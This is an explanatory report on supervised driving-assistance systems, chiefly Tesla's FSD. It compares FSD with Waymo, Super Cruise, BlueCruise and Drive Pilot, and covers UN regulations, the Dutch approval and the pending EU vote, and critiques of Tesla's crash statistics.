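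Bad weather affects both settings, but it is more dangerous at higher speeds. A driver needs 32 metres to stop at 25 mph and 116 metres at 65 mph, so if fog limits the view to 100 metres, the faster driver can't stop in time for something standing in the lane. The nine crashes in glare, fog and dust that NHTSA is analysing concern this kind of mismatch between visibility and speed.

A car can also cross the median that separates opposing traffic on a highway. On 22 August 2026, a Model Y left the southbound side of Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and struck an SUV head-on, killing the SUV's driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, reports that Tesla told the regulator that driver assistance was engaged, but again which system has not been made public.

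The reporting rule covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, and a car at 65 mph travels about 870 metres in that time. The entry therefore doesn't establish whether the software or the driver was steering when the car left the road, which is a reason to want the full record. It does show that an error on a highway can reach people on the other side.

### Why Waymo began with city streets

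Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, left highways until later, which may seem odd if they are easier to automate. It opened a service with nobody at the wheel to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020 and later served dense parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it began taking public passengers on freeways only in November 2025. Tesla started with highways and then moved to city streets.

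A Tesla driver is supposed to correct the software, so Tesla could begin on highways, where it needed the fewest corrections. Several other carmakers also limit their hands-free systems to highways. A Waymo car, by contrast, has no driver, so if something breaks, it has to reach a safe stop by itself. At 25 mph it can often pull up at the kerb. On a freeway it may have to cross two lanes of fast traffic to reach a shoulder, and stopping where it is could be deadly.

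Speed matters too, because early software makes mistakes, and a company can more easily accept that risk at 25 mph than at 65. City passengers also take a lot of short trips, which gave companies a business reason to start in cities.

Low failure rates are also harder to verify. If failures are random, a company has to drive about three times the target average distance between failures, without having one, to be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the target. In the simple model, that means 3,000 city miles or 300,000 highway miles. At the speeds in the table, one car would need 150 hours to drive the city miles and about 4,600 hours to drive the highway miles. Simulation and test tracks can supply more of the rare events, but then the company has to show that those events resemble real ones.

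Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, lent employees a supervised highway driving system around 2013 and filmed them using it. The software drove well enough on the highway that people stopped watching it, and some napped or put on make-up while the car drove. So Google gave up on handing control back to a person and aimed for a car that would need no driver.

City driving is still difficult for robotaxis, even though they started there. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into Waymo cars that failed to stop or slow fully for school buses, and the NTSB opened its own several months later, Claims Journal reports. A robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to correct that mistake, whereas a person supervising FSD would have a fair chance of doing so, since a school bus is large, yellow and visible well in advance.

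## How do other carmakers and regulators divide the task?

General Motors and Ford allow hands-free driving mainly on highways they have mapped, and a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let the driver watch a film in slow motorway traffic and gave ten seconds' warning before handing back control. Mercedes has since dropped it from its new cars. In Europe, a carmaker needs approval before it can sell a system like FSD, while in the United States it can sell one without prior approval, and the regulator investigates if something goes wrong.

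### Hands-free on mapped highways

General Motors (GM) introduced Super Cruise in 2017, and Ford followed with BlueCruise in 2021. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to supervise them as closely as FSD. The main difference is that they offer hands-free driving only on approved roads, which the car identifies by comparing its position with a map.

GM said in late 2025 that its network covered about 600,000 miles in the United States and Canada. Ford's covers about 130,000 miles of North American highway. GM's is larger partly because it includes some undivided highways, where the driver still has to deal with traffic lights and stop signs.

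Super Cruise tracks the driver's head and eyes with an infrared camera on the steering column. A light bar on the steering wheel glows green when the driver may let go. If the driver looks away for too long, the bar flashes green, then red with beeps or a vibrating seat, and then a voice tells the driver to take over. BlueCruise starts with a message behind the wheel, then adds chimes and short jabs of the brakes. GM's light bar is well designed because it sits close to the driver's view of the road, whereas FSD's silent yellow notice appears on the centre screen.

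The map also makes some takeovers predictable. If the approved stretch ends a mile ahead, a car at 70 mph has 51 seconds to tell the driver.

But a map can't show that a car has stopped in the lane. While investigating BlueCruise, NHTSA reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car is traveling at 62 mph or above, to reduce false detections. A driver could therefore have their hands off the wheel on an approved highway, as Ford allows, and get no warning of a stopped car ahead.

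### Looking away in a traffic jam

German regulators approved Mercedes's Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023. InsideEVs reports that the US version worked only on certain highways, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and where the car could read the lane markings. It also needed a car in front to follow, according to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*. In Germany, Mercedes later raised the limit from 60 to 95 km/h; T3 describes the faster version.

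Within those limits the driver could look away completely. When Drive Pilot needed to hand back control, the driver had ten seconds to respond. If the driver didn't, the car braked to a standstill with its hazard lights on and called for help.

The car has to keep driving during those ten seconds even if a part has just failed, so it needs backup systems. Mercedes-Benz lists redundant braking, steering, electrical and positioning systems. Drive Pilot was expensive, at €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report.

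Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in January 2026 and has also removed it from the updated EQS, the two models that had offered it. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that the system's practical use had been limited and that Mercedes now plans to go straight to Level 4, with production cars after 2030. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* adds that Mercedes had ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the lidar.

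The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system that works on city streets and highways while the driver watches. It went on sale first in China. WardsAuto reported that a US launch would follow in 2026, but the system was still "upcoming" in the mid-November headline *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* (Stevens, 2026).

### Four systems side by side

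The road and speed limits for Super Cruise and BlueCruise are as of 2025, and those for Drive Pilot are from when Mercedes sold it.

| | FSD | Super Cruise | BlueCruise | Drive Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | Almost any | Mapped highways | Mapped highways | Some motorways, in fair weather |
| Top speed | Driver can start it below 85 mph (US) | 85 mph | About 80 mph | 40 mph (US), 95 km/h (Germany) |
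| Monitoring | Cabin camera, with steering torque as backup | Infrared camera on the driver's face | Camera on the driver's face | Camera checks that the driver is available |
| Warnings | Message, then sounds | Green light, red light with beeps or vibration, voice | Message, chimes, brake jabs | Takeover request that grows more urgent over ten seconds |
| If the driver doesn't respond | Stops with hazard lights on | Stops in its lane and calls for help | Slows down while still steering | Stops with hazard lights on and calls for help |
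| Who drives in law | The human | The human | The human | In Germany the human, who may look away; US states differ |
| In new cars in late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Under German traffic law, the person who switches on a Level 3 system such as Mercedes's Drive Pilot is still the driver. They may turn away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Reports on Drive Pilot often simplify this by saying that Mercedes took over legal responsibility for the driving.

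### What UN Regulation 171 requires

European regulators assess Level 2 systems under UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. The original text, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Carmakers also need a way to deal with repeated short glances.

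UNECE sets the latest time for each warning above 10 km/h. For a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, the limits are:

| Time since looking away | What the car must do by then | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Tell the driver to look at the road | 156 m |
| 8 seconds | Repeat this more strongly, with sound or vibration | 250 m |
| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control at once | 407 m |
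| 18 seconds | Begin a safe stop | 563 m |

FSD's US software may be far more lenient. In Teslarati's informal test, the first alert took about 31 seconds, six times the UN limit.

The driver is allowed more time with hands off the wheel. The car must prompt the driver to hold the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. It must add sound or vibration within another ten seconds, and begin to stop within ten more. The original text therefore did not allow hands-free driving.

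UNECE rules require better protection for an unresponsive driver than Tesla promises in its manual. A system that can change lanes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane on a highway before stopping, where that is safe. UNECE is more lenient about lockouts, which it requires only after more than one such stop in a drive, while Tesla withdraws FSD after the first.

The rules on a system's own limits are much looser. The system must "aim to" detect them and notify the driver immediately when it does. If it detects a limit coming up, it must give "appropriate lead time", but the rules don't specify how many seconds. The carmaker must list the limits the system can't detect and convince the regulator that they don't make it unsafe. The rules therefore allow the system to fail without warning in some cases. UNECE also concedes that monitoring can't directly detect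 a driver whose mind has wandered.

Carmakers must give drivers free information about what the system can and can't do, in language a non-technical person can understand. They may not mislead customers about its abilities or its level of automation. According to the introduction, marketing should also avoid terms that national authorities have judged misleading. This became relevant when Germany objected to the name "Full Self-Driving".

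### How the Level 3 rules differ

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from 2023.

The driver can't sleep or climb into the back. The car checks for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must detect at least two within the previous 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

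Under Regulation 157, a takeover request must become more urgent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning its emergency stop, unless there has been a severe failure. This guarantees the driver a minimum time to take over, whereas Regulation 171 limits how long the car can wait before responding to an inattentive driver.

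At 95 km/h, a car travels 264 metres in ten seconds. Ten seconds is ample for the average driver in the takeover studies, though not for the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's unhurried test. But a Level 3 car stops by itself if the driver is too slow to take over, so the slowest drivers are much less dangerous than they would be with FSD.

### Approval before sale, or investigation afterwards

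US carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA checks them once they are on the road. Tesla does not need federal approval before it releases a new version of FSD. NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall, but this is slow, and its poor-visibility investigation has had no public outcome in more than two years.

European regulators examine a system before customers get it. This can catch faults before anyone is hurt, but it also delays any safety benefit. No approval process can test every junction, so Europe also needs checks after sale.

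US rules can be stricter for systems that require less of the driver. According to WardsAuto, carmakers have to get Level 3 cars approved state by state, which is a complex process. Drive Pilot worked in only two states, while FSD is available nationwide. This difference makes legal sense because a person using FSD remains the driver the whole time, but it gives carmakers a reason to stay at Level 2.

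### The Dutch approval

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first European regulator to approve FSD. Popa reports that the review took eighteen months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of European driving. Drivers in the Dutch market must complete a tutorial and quiz.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, gives a different distance, 1.8 million kilometres. The agency also describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own and over 3,000 hours of testing, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. It compared test cars running FSD with the latest Teslas without it. That is fairer than a comparison with the average car, which is older and has fewer safety features. But people driving a test car may supervise it better than an owner who has used FSD for months.

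RDW adds that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". It doesn't define a relevant incident or make clear whether FSD was on the whole time. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so ordinary driving would produce about 0.12 deaths over 24 million kilometres. The record is reassuring about frequent crashes, but the distance is still too short to learn much about fatal ones.

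In its April explanation, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict driver monitoring. By June the claim was "at least as safe", which is easier to defend. The agency now requires monthly reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones.

It also warns that the US and European versions are not comparable. US crashes are therefore weaker evidence against the European version, and Tesla can't use US safety figures to support it either.

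### Why one approval wasn't enough

Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* says RDW's approval of FSD relies on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is equally safe. Some reports say that RDW approved FSD under Regulation 171, but FSD doesn't fully comply with that regulation. An Article 39 approval applies only in the country that grants it, and in any others that choose to recognise it, until the EU authorises it across the EU.

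UN delegates endorsed wider rules for assisted driving in January 2026, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The rules allow a car to start manoeuvres by itself while the driver's hands are off the wheel on motorways, but require hands on the wheel elsewhere. FSD conflicts with them because it also allows this combination on city streets.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, says the exemption could change the rules for all carmakers. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* explains that, after an EU-wide authorisation, the Commission would have to seek a matching change to Regulation 171 under Article 40. Other carmakers could then sell similar systems without an exemption.

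### Who has accepted it

*Tesla FSD Now Permitted in 11 European Countries* (Herger, 2026) lists the eleven countries that allowed FSD by 13 November: the Netherlands, Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Italy has since become the twelfth. Popa reports that the first five countries to follow the Netherlands did no testing of their own.

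EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A committee of national representatives may vote on 15 December. France will vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Germany also supports approval after agreeing changes with Tesla, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

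If all twelve countries joined France and Germany, the 14 would have about 62% of the population. Adding any one of Spain, Poland or Romania would then meet both the country and population thresholds. But accepting FSD at home doesn't commit a country to vote for it, and Estonia was undecided when Just Auto reported on its position.

Jakobi reports that the Commission has also said FSD needs further technical changes before EU-wide approval. If the countries reject EU-wide approval, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

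### What other regulators objected to

The main objection has been speeding. The version that RDW approved could exceed the detected limit by up to 50%, reaching 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. Sweden said it might oppose approval for this reason, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), ETSC asked governments to reject two of FSD's speed functions.

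Regulation 171 supports part of this complaint. Drivers may choose a maximum speed above the limit, but the system must not let them set a default margin for exceeding it. In November RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, presumably so that it no longer works as a default. Tesla also made attention alerts come sooner and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

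At 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street, a car has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the limit. At 55 km/h it has 1.21 times as much, a substantial improvement.

EVMagz reports that regulators also questioned FSD's name and how it would cope with icy roads. Finland was among the countries with concerns but approved FSD in November, according to Euronews' *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (2026).

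Estonian and Danish officials answered concerns about speeding by pointing out that the driver remains responsible. That is correct in law, but it doesn't show that drivers can do what the law requires. ETSC's *Briefing* argues more convincingly that when a car starts a manoeuvre by itself at a junction or pedestrian crossing, a driver whose foot isn't already on the brake may have almost no chance to stop it. In a letter to ministers, ETSC also asks whether anyone assessed overreliance during months of ordinary use. RDW doesn't address that question in its published account of its tests.

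### The confidential safety file

The evidence behind the approval is secret. In emails going back to late 2024, Tesla asked RDW to keep every document from the safety assessment confidential, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉施压，欧洲监管机构对FSD安全测评数据保密* (2026), which relays Reuters reporting. In April 2025, Tesla wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release them. RDW says it decided on its own to withhold them to protect trade secrets. Six other national regulators, including those of Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refuse to publish the data.

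Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that the tests and their results should be public. Frank Mütze of ETSC said that unless they are published, people can only trust that RDW did the necessary work.

The dispute intensified in June, when Reuters reported that Tesla had given regulators US safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had not relied on those statistics (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*).

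RDW's own testing largely addresses the complaint about the US figures, but it does little to address the complaint about secrecy, because outsiders can't check the testing either. The agency could keep Tesla's code and engineering documents confidential and still publish how often test drivers had to intervene, which rules FSD breaks, and how it judged FSD to be equally safe despite breaking them. Governments are about to vote on a system for some 450 million people, who can reasonably expect to see that information.

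### A narrow domain or a broad one?

Suppose someone drives 12,000 miles a year, with 5,000 on mapped highways and another 300 in motorway jams suitable for Drive Pilot. Drive Pilot would cover 2.5% of the miles and BlueCruise about 44%, while FSD could cover nearly all of them. The driver could look away only during Drive Pilot's 300 miles, which would take 15 hours at an average of 20 mph. The US subscription would therefore cost about $167 per hour of free time, which helps explain why few people wanted it.

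A narrow domain makes a system's limits easier to predict. Engineers can test it more thoroughly, and the car can use a map or a speed reading to determine when to hand back control. With FSD, the driver still has to judge whether a street is suitable, and the Dutch approval doesn't change that. RDW's head of type approval, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said FSD could be used in all road conditions, including narrow streets used by cyclists, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*.

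Many drivers may still prefer supervised help everywhere to not having to supervise in a traffic jam, and Mercedes evidently thinks so. But when hands-free driving is limited to mapped highways, as it largely is at GM and Ford, drivers have at least one less judgement to make. Tesla could do something similar by blocking FSD at junctions where it has repeatedly failed, or in fog too thick for its cameras. The junction restriction would only need a map, while the fog restriction would depend on the car recognising the fog.

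## What do crash records show about supervised driving?

In Tesla's own records, its cars have about half as many serious crashes per mile with FSD on as when driven manually on the same types of road. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that FSD causes the difference, because drivers choose when to turn it on. The federal crash reports can't show this either, because they don't include mileage.

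FSD needs a supervisor, so a safety comparison should measure the car and driver together. The ideal comparison is with the same driver in the same car, on the same roads and in the same weather, without FSD. Tesla could test this by giving volunteers FSD only on randomly chosen days, but its published figures come from ordinary driving.

### Tesla's figures by road type

Tesla calls a collision "major" if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. In July 2026, 凤凰网 reported Tesla's US averages of one major collision every 5.5 million miles with FSD on and one every 2.2 million miles in manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

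Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for the European exemption, has a breakdown by road type. It covers North America from January to October 2025.

| Road type | Major collisions with FSD | Miles per major collision, FSD | Miles per major collision, manual | FSD's rate compared with manual (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 8.5 million | 4.7 million | 45% lower (34–54%) |
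| Arterial roads | 29 | 6.9 million | 2.2 million | 69% lower (55–78%) |
| Urban collectors | 162 | 2.6 million | 1.3 million | 50% lower (41–57%) |
| Local streets | 49 | 1.7 million | 1.0 million | 40% lower (21–55%) |

Arterial roads carry through traffic and have few driveways, while urban collectors are the slower main streets of a town. FSD does better on all four road types, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

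FSD's major collision rate fell by 43% on urban collector roads from 2024 to 2025 and rose by 17% on highways, though chance could easily account for the highway increase. The data end around the time Tesla was moving from version 13 to version 14, so they mostly cover older software than owners use today.

Tesla has much less data from Europe. By late July, it had recorded no major collisions in 41.9 million highway kilometres driven with FSD. At the North American rate, manual driving would produce about five or six over that distance. The European number would probably be lower, since Tesla finds driving safer there. On other roads, Tesla recorded six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres and presented this as 2.8 times safer than manual driving. With only six collisions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6.

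In July, Tesla claimed that FSD Supervised was 5.2 times safer across Europe overall. By September, it claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres, according to *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026).

### What counts as a crash with FSD

Tesla also counts "minor" collisions, in which no restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. This threshold works well for collisions between cars but badly for those with pedestrians, because a 1,900 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 mph slows by only about 2 km/h. Unless a restraint deploys, even a fatal collision of this kind would count as neither major nor minor.

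The gap affects manual driving too, so it distorts the comparison only if FSD does better or worse around pedestrians than around cars. Whether it does is one of the main things people want to know about FSD on city streets.

Tesla counts a collision as an FSD crash if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. That window is long enough to include many silent failures, since drivers are predicted to take an average of 2.2 seconds to respond to an urgent problem. But if FSD drives into the wrong lane and the driver switches it off and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual.

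NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window, which would include the wrong-lane crash but also crashes that drivers cause themselves well after an ordinary takeover. Neither window is clearly right, and Tesla could publish the results for both.

### How highway miles can create an advantage

As a made-up example, suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, and cars have 0.2 crashes per million highway miles and 1 crash per million city miles with or without it.

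| | With FSD | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 80 million | 40 million |
| Highway crashes | 16 | 8 |
| City miles | 20 million | 60 million |
| City crashes | 20 | 60 |
| Crashes per million miles, all roads | 0.36 | 0.68 |

FSD's overall crash rate is 47% lower, purely because people use it more on highways.

Tesla's real figures show a milder version of this effect. In the 2025 data, highways made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manual miles. Across all roads, FSD's major collision rate was 61% lower than the manual rate. If FSD had kept its major collision rate on each road type but driven the same mix of roads as the manual fleet, its overall rate would have been 48% lower than the manual rate. Road mix explains part of the gap, but most of it remains.

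A change in where FSD is driven can also make its crash rate look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a Tesla critic, notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If the crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, that change would have raised FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%.

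### Ten times safer, or seven

In July 2025 Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was 10 times safer than the average American car. That figure included driving on Autopilot, which people use mainly on highways. Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation in November 2025 and lowered its claim to seven times.

Kirkham and Levy investigated these numbers for Reuters in May 2026, in an article republished by Carrier Management (2026). The largest problem they found was that Tesla counted its own crashes only if restraints such as airbags deployed, but compared them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many cars are towed without their airbags having deployed, so the average car looked worse than it should have.

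The same federal data include airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, used those deployments to redo the original calculation for Reuters. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot travelled about three times as far between airbag crashes as the average car, not 10 times as originally calculated. Two other researchers checked his work. Benedetti warned that the result didn't mean FSD was three times safer, because the calculation still had other flaws.

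Vehicle age is one factor that skews Tesla's crash comparison. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make have more crash-avoidance features. Reuters also criticised the five-second window. Of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method, 10 called the results misleading marketing.

On 16 June two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, raised these objections in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment a Tesla uses to report it, so Tesla's data may miss some of the worst crashes. They asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them.

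Tesla didn't respond to detailed questions from Reuters. Its main defence is in the method it published before the investigation. Tesla argues there that tow-away crashes are the closest federal match for its major collisions, since another federal database consists mostly of crashes that only damage property. It also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which would make the average car look safer than it is.

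Both points are reasonable, but neither explains why Tesla didn't use the airbag counts in the database it had already chosen.

The method is also weak where Tesla splits the US average by road type. Federal data have no comparable split, so Tesla divided the overall US rate in the same proportions as crashes in its own manually driven cars. It estimated the US average for minor collisions in a similar way, from the ratio of minor to major collisions in Teslas. The comparison for minor collisions therefore includes no count of them in other companies' cars.

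Tesla also says FSD could save more than 32,000 lives a year in the United States. This estimate assumes that Teslas on FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer. A Tesla policy manager nevertheless used the figure in an email asking Swedish regulators to approve FSD, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

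In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed Tesla's November 2025 report and wrote that "we can conclude nothing useful" from its claims. His criticism is fair for the comparison with the average car, but the comparison between Teslas, which Tesla calls the most direct, deserves more credit.

### What the comparison between Teslas leaves out

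Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes the mismatch in crash severity and much of the difference in vehicle age. Some age difference remains because the dashboard's FSD miles come only from cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, while the manual miles come from Teslas of any generation with active safety features.

People who pay for FSD may also be older, richer or more cautious than other Tesla owners, and any of these could affect how often they crash. The same person may use FSD on a clear afternoon and switch it off in heavy rain. A crash in the rain then counts as a manual-driving crash, which makes FSD look safer. FSD could instead look less safe if people turn it on because they are tired.

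Tesla concedes much of this in the dashboard, though its executives have been much less careful. The company acknowledges that it cannot control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, and it warns readers not to treat the results as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

If the under-reporting that NHTSA suspects in its poor-visibility investigation also affected the 2025 data, FSD's reported crash rate would be too low. But to erase the 48% advantage, Tesla would need to have missed about 360 major collisions with FSD on, nearly as many as the 382 it counted.

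That seems unlikely, especially since Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with the Dutch regulator, including checks on whether FSD was on in each crash. But several smaller biases together could explain a good part of the difference.

### Fewer emergencies, but more crashes per emergency

Tesla also measures near misses by counting how often automatic emergency braking activates, which happens when a collision is imminent. It activated 73% to 84% less often per mile with FSD on, depending on the road type.

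Major collisions fell by less than activations did, so there were more collisions per activation. Tesla recorded 382 major collisions and about 67,000 activations with FSD on, or 5.7 collisions per 1,000 activations, compared with 2.7 in manual driving.

One harmless explanation is that people often follow too closely or brake late, which sets off emergency braking in situations that would have ended safely anyway. FSD drives more smoothly, so most of the emergency braking it prevents may be of this kind.

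The more worrying explanation is that FSD and emergency braking use the same cameras, so glare that hides a stopped car from one may also hide it from the other. The car could then crash without emergency braking activating. The totals can't distinguish between the two explanations, but they suggest that serious crashes have fallen less than emergency braking activations.

### The errors that drivers catch

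The crash rate with FSD on depends on the driver's interventions as well as the software's driving. If the software makes a serious error every 2,000 miles and drivers miss one in 1,000 of them, the car crashes every 2 million miles. Software that makes five times as many errors has the same crash rate if drivers miss only one in 5,000.

Rough estimates for FSD suggest how much drivers may contribute to safety. Before version 15, Electrek's estimate implied about one critical intervention every 2,000 miles, while Tesla reports one major collision every 5.5 million miles, or about 2,750 critical interventions for each major collision. Many of the errors that led drivers to intervene would have caused a minor crash or none, but drivers were probably preventing a lot of serious crashes.

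Two former Tesla employees told Reuters they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second because FSD hadn't recognised pedestrians in a crossing. They labelled video for training the software and had seen footage that a special team reviewed for near misses. Reuters did not see the clips. If the accounts are accurate, those incidents appear in Tesla's crash statistics only as crash-free miles with FSD on.

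Crash figures for supervised driving include the effect of the driver's corrections. That is appropriate for judging whether supervised driving is safe, but it is a flaw when someone uses the figures to argue that the software is safer than a human or that the driver can start texting. Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla would look at the safety statistics and allow texting within a month or two. Statistics collected from drivers who were supposed to be watching the road can't show what would happen if they stopped.

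Tesla has more relevant data. Former employees said two large screens in its Utah office showed how far FSD drove between interventions. One recalled that the distance went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement.

### What carmakers must report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a crash must be reported if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle was towed.

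Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total. Lambert, who is often harsh on Tesla, accepts that this high share isn't necessarily a problem, because Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance than other carmakers' drivers do. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, while carmakers whose cars don't do this may never learn of a crash.

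The reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate because NHTSA doesn't require carmakers to submit the miles driven. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That would be one reported crash every 420,000 miles if Tesla drivers used the systems for 100 million miles that month, or one every 4.2 million miles if they used them for a billion.

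From January to September 2026, reported airbag crashes with Tesla's driver-assistance systems rose by 160% on highways, to 536, and by 186% on other roads, to 414. Motorhead treats this as evidence that FSD is getting worse. But the counts include Autopilot, and the crash rate rose only if mileage grew more slowly than crashes. FSD mileage grew by about 350% from 2024 to 2025.

The senators want NHTSA to require data on mileage, road type and operating conditions. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, and the order can serve that purpose without these data. But a regulator can't tell whether a defect is becoming more common without knowing how much people are driving.

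### What Tesla redacts

In virtually every report, Tesla redacts the crash description, the software version, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating domain. It says this is confidential business information. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their crash descriptions.

The public can still see the city, month, time, vehicle, road type and speed before the crash. Lambert uses these details to match reports to crashes in the local news. One was the collision across the median in Vineland, New Jersey. Neither the police account nor the news coverage mentioned driver assistance, so without Tesla's report the public would have had no reason to connect the crash with Autopilot or FSD.

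*Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes another match. A 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri, and its driver died. Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but redacted the details. It is unclear here too which system was on and what was steering, although the headline names Autopilot.

These matches are good evidence that police accounts and news coverage can miss the involvement of driver assistance, but they are not enough to reliably estimate how often it causes deaths. Publishing the software version and the crash description would help determine what caused each crash, but wouldn't improve that estimate.

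### Insurance studies and driver monitoring

In 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars using insurance claims and police-reported crashes. They found little evidence that it prevented crashes beyond what features such as emergency braking already did. Nissans with the system crashed less often even on slower roads, where drivers were unlikely to be using it, so something else about the cars probably explained the difference.

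These studies don't isolate FSD, which handles far more of the driving than either system. Insurance data usually show which features a car has, but not whether the driver was using them. Benedetti's calculation doesn't isolate FSD either, because it combines FSD with Autopilot. Neither the studies nor the calculation tests the effect of FSD's driver monitoring.

Tesla reports that on highways, its cabin cameras detected 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD on and 1.34 in manual driving. It concludes that drivers are less tired with FSD and that the monitoring works. But the count could also be lower because the cameras miss more tired drivers when FSD is on. Someone would have to review the video independently of the software to distinguish between these explanations.

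Tesla's software updates offer a better way to study the monitoring. The company releases them in waves, so for a few weeks similar cars run different versions. If an update changed only how long drivers could look away, researchers could compare crashes and late interventions in cars with and without it. Tesla usually changes the driving software at the same time, so it would have to release the monitoring change separately.

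## What are drivers told, and who is responsible after a crash?

Tesla tells FSD drivers in its manual that they are always responsible for driving safely, but the company and Elon Musk have promoted FSD as able to drive in all conditions, even while the owner makes coffee. After a crash, the driver is usually held responsible for any traffic offence. A jury can still make Tesla pay part of the damages, as one did in 2025 over an Autopilot crash, and NHTSA can seek a recall even if the driver was careless.

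### The manual and the marketing

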